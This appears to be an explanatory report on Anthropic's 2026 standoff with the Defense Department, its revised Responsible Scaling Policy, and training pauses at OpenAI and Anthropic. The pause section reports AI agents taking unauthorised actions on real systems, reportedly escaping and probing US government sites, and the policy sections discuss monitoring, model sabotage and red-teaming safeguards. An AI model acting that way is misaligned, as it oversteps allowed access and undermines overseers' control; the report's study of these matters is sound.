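Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, lost a military customer in 2026 because it would not drop two limits on their use. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and could not see how the department used Claude.

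In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording for every contract through which the department bought AI. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on AI-controlled lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, though he might drop that objection as models improved. He objected to surveillance because he thought AI made possible kinds of monitoring that existing law had not anticipated, a problem that more reliable models would not fix. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

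Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped another promise, to pause training under certain conditions, but it kept these limits despite the government's threats.

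The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if that activity had nothing to do with defence. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

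These penalties threatened far more revenue than the contract could bring in, which was at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least twenty times as much. Anthropic gave this estimate while seeking an injunction, and the government pointed out that the company's valuation had since risen. Lin replied that her preliminary injunction of March 26 had prevented much of the harm. Whatever the exact loss, the refusal was a much more costly signal than a face-recognition pledge that gave up a few dollars a month.

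A competitor can only take a company's customers, but the US government could also try to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic, and it claimed the power to make Anthropic supply its product. Google had faced similar pressure from officials over its licence in China. Hegseth's January order applied to all suppliers, as a binding rule requiring restraint would, but it required them to give up restraint.

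### The government's case

The government argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, this is a serious military objection, because an officer facing an attack may have no time to call.

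Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The question made Michael wonder whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that he did not object to this use of Claude.

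Anthropic showed the court that it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might train its values into the next version without telling anyone. This risk is harder to dismiss, because the department needs new versions to keep up and testing may not reveal everything a model will refuse to do. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. It said Anthropic was different because the department could not trust the company.

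These arguments give the department good reasons to choose another supplier, which nobody disputed it could do, but much weaker reasons to forbid a defence contractor to use Claude for its payroll. The government's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude days before he called the company a threat. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

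### Who took the work

Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal for classified work. OpenAI said it had three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. Tech Policy Press's *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* calls this perplexing, because Anthropic's negotiations appear to have failed over the first two.

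The wording of OpenAI's contract partly explains this. The department "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes", according to a press article that the AI Incident Database republished, and the clauses on intelligence work refer to existing laws and policies. Anthropic wanted to forbid the two uses even where they were lawful. If OpenAI's clause simply follows the law, the government can loosen it by changing the law or, where the clause refers to policy, the policy.

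OpenAI also relied on other protections. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* said that the company's models would run only in the cloud, that it would keep its own safety systems, and that its staff would stay involved. OpenAI was confident that these measures, together with the contract and the law, ruled out both uses. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". The Intercept (2026) reported that, after criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced stricter terms, including an assurance that the department's intelligence agencies would not use the service.

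Anthropic's stand may have made it easier for OpenAI to get those additions, since the department had just lost one supplier and the public was watching. If so, the refusal had a benefit not reflected in sales figures. But the department has not published the full contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection they give.

By May the department had agreements with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. Michael said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved away from Anthropic, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The work on Maven, the programme Google decided to leave in 2018, had moved months earlier, and its users now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said they liked the newer ChatGPT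 much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had an interest in saying so, but he also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic.

In October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Rivals had therefore taken over almost all of Anthropic's work for the Pentagon. It is not known whether they also supply tools for the two uses that Anthropic refused.

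### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts because they rested on separate laws. One law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. On August 27 Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and struck down the designation made under that law. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism of the government, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She blocked the ban across federal agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the department free to choose another supplier.

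The other law, from 2018, is broader. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under it by two votes to one. The majority read the law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good motives. It found that Anthropic met that test by training Claude to behave in certain ways, since the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI.

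The judges could disagree about the definition of a risk because the two laws use different words, but they also disagreed about the government's motive. The appeals court's account of that motive is more worrying for a company considering similar limits, because a company might avoid retaliation for criticism by negotiating quietly, but it can avoid a penalty for the refusal itself only by giving in. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking designation. She thought the law required deception or subversion and did not cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly.

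In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former US officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would threaten all defence contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

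As of early December 2026, Anthropic alone has kept both limits, and the designation under the 2018 law still shuts it out of defence work. Some parts of the government have been less strict. In April, senior White House officials discussed collaborating with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cybersecurity. According to press reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos at about the same time.

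## AI developers' promises to pause, 2023 to early 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a new safety policy that left out its best-known promise, made in 2023, to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. The same day, Hegseth met Amodei to demand that the company drop its limits on military use, which Anthropic kept. The two decisions were probably unrelated, because staff had been able to read drafts much like the new policy for at least three months, according to Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

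### How the policy of 2023 worked

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first to publish a safety framework, a policy that states which safeguards each model ability requires, and named it the Responsible Scaling Policy. AI models did little besides chat at the time, so the policy dealt mostly with dangers that did not exist yet, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

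Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model's abilities passed a threshold, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The safeguards were meant to prevent misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without restrictions. Anthropic defined ASL-2, which covered its existing models, and ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely open because it did not yet know what stronger models would need.

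Anthropic planned to test its models every three months, or sooner if the effective computing power behind them grew fourfold. The tests were meant to identify a model while it would still need about six times as much effective computing power to become dangerous. A model that passed should therefore have stayed below that point until the next test.

Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures.

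Anthropic's pledge was conditional, and the company itself judged whether the conditions were met, as DuPont had with its 1975 pledge on CFCs. Anthropic chose the thresholds, ran the tests and decided whether its safeguards were good enough. But it also published a testing schedule and the safeguards for the next level, so outsiders could hold it to a more specific standard than DuPont's "reputable evidence". In 2024 Anthropic reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict abilities that confidently. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal and lengthened the testing interval to six months.

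### What the pledge achieved

To meet the policy's ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. That month it also narrowed the standard's security requirements, which no longer covered theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the safeguards than from theft.

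It was harder to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. By early 2026 Anthropic's models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the results did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

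The same difficulty arose with AI research, where one threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to make a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold. It admitted that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

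Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold passed, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic's record here is mixed. It says it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without being sure its models needed them, but it could afford those safeguards, and it never reached the point where the policy required it to stop.

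### The clauses about competitors

Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. The company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it.

The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk in that case and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

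Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund. In April 2025, OpenAI added a competitor clause to one of these, its Preparedness Framework. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, though this requires little if the rival has almost none.

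With such clauses, each company's promise depends on the least careful developer. Suppose five rivals can build a dangerous model, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of protecting it properly. There is then a 41 percent chance that at least one will fail to do so. If that happens, a company with a clause like Anthropic's may lower its own safeguards, which could give the next company grounds to do the same.

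### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company removed this language in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. The company writes that it "cannot commit" to doing the latter on its own.

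| Model ability | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals | What it recommends for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that small groups will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert-backed teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against state-backed thieves |
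| Sabotaging important work while people rely on the model | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, and on how Anthropic monitors it | A strong argument that the model will not commit such sabotage |
| Doubling the pace of AI progress | Fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish reports with outside review | A strong argument that neither states, insiders nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe |

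Anthropic weakened its promise about future models, though, as Williams and Freund point out, it did not weaken any safeguard already in use. Its old policy started from demanding safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them, while the new one starts from lower safeguards and adds stronger ones only if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic also dropped the threshold based on an entry-level researcher's work, which it had just found hard to rule out. The next threshold is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

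The company added two kinds of disclosure. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report in which it assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it is going ahead. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it calls "not hard commitments" but promises to grade itself on. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate body of trustees must also approve the report.

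An appendix contains what remains of the promise to wait. It covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass the new threshold for AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival introduces at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay.

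Neither promise to delay covers a careless competitor close behind, the case that worries Anthropic most. The first promise also lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. With a six-month lead, Anthropic could wait four months for its safeguards and still be ahead. But if the safeguards needed two years, the promise would delay it by six months at most, and it would then be free to continue without them.

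### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. It writes that if one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow AI development without help from regulators.

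The argument is stronger than the usual excuse that rivals will take over abandoned sales, because the rivals' models could be more dangerous than the one they replace. If Anthropic paused and rivals took over 60 percent of the use its new model would have had, with models twice as dangerous per user, total harm from that use would rise by 20 percent. But this leaves out the effect of a pause on everyone else. Rivals might hurry less if the company they were chasing had stopped. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have spurred others to act.

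Anthropic also states that the situation it fears, in which a careless rival forces it to choose between its promise and its position, "has not yet arisen". The competitor clause of 2024 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in that situation, so rivals' behaviour does not by itself explain why it had to drop the promise. The rewrite matters most where that clause would not have helped, when Anthropic is among the first to reach a threshold and no rival has yet done anything wrong.

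Anthropic's other reasons explain more. Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and the US government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the safeguards that the higher levels seemed to require were beyond any one company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". If the policy had required that level of security, keeping the promise could have meant stopping indefinitely. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

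### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The critics mostly object to the breach of trust, since few of them wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought abandoning it was right, but he also thought people should be held accountable for breaking promises.

The dispute is partly about how firm the promise had looked. The policy always allowed Anthropic to revise it. But when a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the conditions, not promising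 that they would never change.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, argued that Anthropic had benefited from seeming firmly committed to its policy. He said that the company and its staff had used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about AI, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. If he is right about the voluntary commitments, the policy served partly to pre-empt regulation. Thomas replied that it was meant to help regulation, by showing that such commitments worked so that legislators could adopt them. Several governments did later require safety frameworks. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment, and that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part.

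Anthropic benefited from its promise for more than two years, while the largest cost would have come later, so making such a conditional pledge is weak evidence of sincerity. The work on ASL-3 is some evidence that Anthropic was sincere. It also counts against a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, that as far as he could recall they had abandoned nearly every expensive safety promise "as soon as the bill comes due". But Anthropic itself described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, so that work is little help in judging whether the company would have accepted the cost of a long pause.

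Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options for Anthropic if its safeguards fell behind. It could pause and lose ground to competitors. It could keep the promise on paper and use the competitor clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own model added little risk even when that was untrue. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, the option they prefer. They had never thought a pause was likely, so they think Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to.

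Even thezvi, who thinks Anthropic broke important promises, agrees that announcing this in advance was better than waiting until the day it needed to break them. The two sides disagree more about how much this openness makes up for. Williams and Freund think the new reports help to compensate for the lost promise, though Anthropic still largely assesses itself. They also fear that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing more in return. In thezvi's view, the remaining commitments are statements of intent, and people can only decide how far to trust Anthropic's leaders.

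The old policy also set a point at which the company had to act, whereas a Risk Report could reveal a serious danger without obliging anyone to act on it. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, welcomed the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single event sets off an alarm.

Anthropic's pledge counts as reversed after two years and five months, because the company reworded it to allow what it had ruled out. The condition for a pause had not yet come up, so nobody can say whether Anthropic would have paused. Its refusal that same week to drop the military limits is better evidence of what it will sacrifice. Even thezvi gives it credit for that, and sees more hope in a company taking a stand now than in one promising to do so later.

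### The versions since

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1 it made clear that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, which it said had been true all along. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, uses stronger wording, stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover. This is still much weaker than a commitment to pause. Version 3.4 also keeps the statement that a lone pause "has not yet arisen" as a problem. Anthropic listed this version as current on December 2.

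Some of the revisions strengthened outside oversight. Since April the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, have been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to veto Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 requires the company to disclose when it has redacted something from the public report. But it also lets Anthropic show the full report to as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, as previously required.

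The threshold for AI research has proved hard to define. In version 3.4, a model meets it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automated research. For example, if developers normally use 3 times as much computing each year and use it 3 times as efficiently, the yearly gain is ninefold, and doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, since twice the work does not necessarily produce twice the progress. The threshold also would not be met this way if AI did much of the research but only made up for a slowdown elsewhere.

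Anthropic has met some of its new, less demanding obligations. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it built an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, which completed a Roadmap goal nearly three months early. Williams and Freund had also argued that a company which blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation to limit the speed of AI development, though he still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

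On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the AI research threshold, based on the speed of its progress and the models it expected to build, not on the abilities of its current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The statements are compatible because the first is about where the research is heading and the second is about a single model. The appendix covers both existing models and those that Anthropic "will imminently develop". Whether Anthropic must now delay therefore depends largely on how close its competitors are and how careful they are, and it judges both itself.

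## Pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but later that year both it and OpenAI paused some of their training. The pauses they disclosed in August and September followed incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during training or tests. In November, Anthropic announced a delay and said that no incident had prompted it.

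The November delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint than a pause after an incident. Even a company that cared only about profit might pause then, because it would have to worry about lawsuits, customers and governments.

| Disclosed | Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold |
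| August 31 | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some tasks still on hold |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | No end date announced |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and trains the model on tasks through trial and error, with rewards for success.

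### The pauses after incidents

Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored limited use and then decided case by case what else could restart. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning began in late July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that many jobs involving Astra, the company's next model, were also still waiting for better security. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

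OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring will continue after the pause, and the company estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. But research as a whole seems to have slowed little. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. That figure doesn't capture the delay to the largest run, which may matter more than many small experiments.

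The August safeguards did not prevent another incident on September 20. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who wrote that the company had stopped "all inference" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model, so this went further than the first pause. OpenAI said it would restart after it had tested the system further and confirmed that it had closed the security gap. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. By November 30 the company was writing about this pause in the past tense, but it does not appear to have said when the pause ended or when its largest run restarted.

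Anthropic disclosed its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By then most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, though some high-risk tasks were awaiting manual review. It had also paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until the testers agreed to stricter practices.

Anthropic had already slowed down before the incidents. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month because it was producing new tasks faster than it could check them, and it found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. These steps are better evidence of voluntary restraint than the summer pause, but the April freeze also had a commercial benefit, since some of the tasks were broken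 and a model learns little from broken tasks.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's first pause a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, noted that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of about $1 trillion. This gave them a commercial reason to look careful, but also a reason not to fall behind.

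### Outside evaluators

In September Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Under the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. By late November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

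Admitting evaluators does not itself slow anything down, but it could make a pause easier to verify, since outsiders cannot see whether a training run has stopped. Evaluators inside the company could also examine the work itself, whereas the auditors of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme mostly checked management procedures. The evaluators' job is to check and report, though, and Anthropic still decides whether to stop a training run.

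### The November delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as people intend. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months. They included several senior leaders of its work on making models more capable, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches.

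Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might grow longer. He wants a federal law to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then do the same.

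Some readers doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a trick. A third pointed to the staff transfers, which are harder to dismiss because a company gives up real research when its best capabilities researchers work on something else.

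### Why the share price does not settle the cost

Anthropic had been a public company for less than two weeks when it announced the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market next opened. If the company was worth about $1 trillion, the rise added about $70 billion to its value, though this alone doesn't show that the delay cost shareholders nothing.

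But a share price reflects all the news at once. Over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts doubted them, but investors might have bought shares in case they were true. If the delay lowered the company's value by 1 percent and everything else raised it by 8 percent, the shares would still have risen by about 7 percent. A rise at the opening can also fade quickly, as 3M's did after the company announced its exit from PFOS.

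Investors might also have welcomed the delay, because it could make an expensive incident less likely or suggest that Anthropic was far enough ahead to wait. In that case the company gave up no profit overall, which would be good for safety but would make the delay weaker evidence that it acted on conscience.

The direct costs of the delay will mostly come later, because Anthropic's current models stay on sale (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). If the next model would have brought in an extra $1 billion a month, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.4 billion in revenue. The loss would be larger if customers switched to a rival's better model in the meantime, and smaller if Anthropic made up some of the time in later stages. The pause in releases may cost more in the short run because it holds back models that Anthropic has already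 trained.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its model gave a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6 percent of the delay, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff can keep finding better methods during the delay.

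The waiting period could achieve more if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research. The forecasters gave median estimates for two milestones, AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. They call their estimates for the longer wait highly uncertain.

| Wait before a new model assists research | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
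|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The first milestone slips by roughly the length of the wait, because researchers always work with models that are older by that amount. The second slips further, because slower research also delays the models that would have sped up the next round of research. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company that could exempt minor updates would lose much less time.

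Amodei's and Lifland's figures are consistent, because Anthropic can lose much of its lead in a six-week delay that hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. But the forecast leaves out any effect on other companies' willingness to slow down, which is a large part of what Amodei hopes to achieve.

### Amodei's defence and his critics

Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

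In September he explained why he favoured slowing down now but had seen little sense in it in 2023. The models in 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. Today's models show these problems. He thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei argues for staying at the frontier so that Anthropic can lead other companies to be more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that by leading, Anthropic also speeds up the field.

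One of the LessWrong commenters illustrated the argument for staying in the race with hypothetical numbers. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first and 60 percent if someone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, staying in the race gives a 70 percent chance of a good outcome, compared with 60 percent if it stops. But this assumes that Anthropic's presence does not make the race more dangerous. If competition from Anthropic makes everyone hurry and lowers both chances by 10 points, staying in gives 60 percent, the same as stopping.

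Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, makes a similar objection. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic draws others into a race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as well as a race toward better safety. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the race to superintelligence, because he considers even Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

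Lifland welcomes Amodei's proposals as a step in the right direction, but disagrees with him mostly about how long a slowdown should last. He thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and the government to seek an international agreement. If no agreement were reached, the companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which is shorter than the year or two he would like. His plan therefore also depends on coordinating with China and on slowing it down with export controls.

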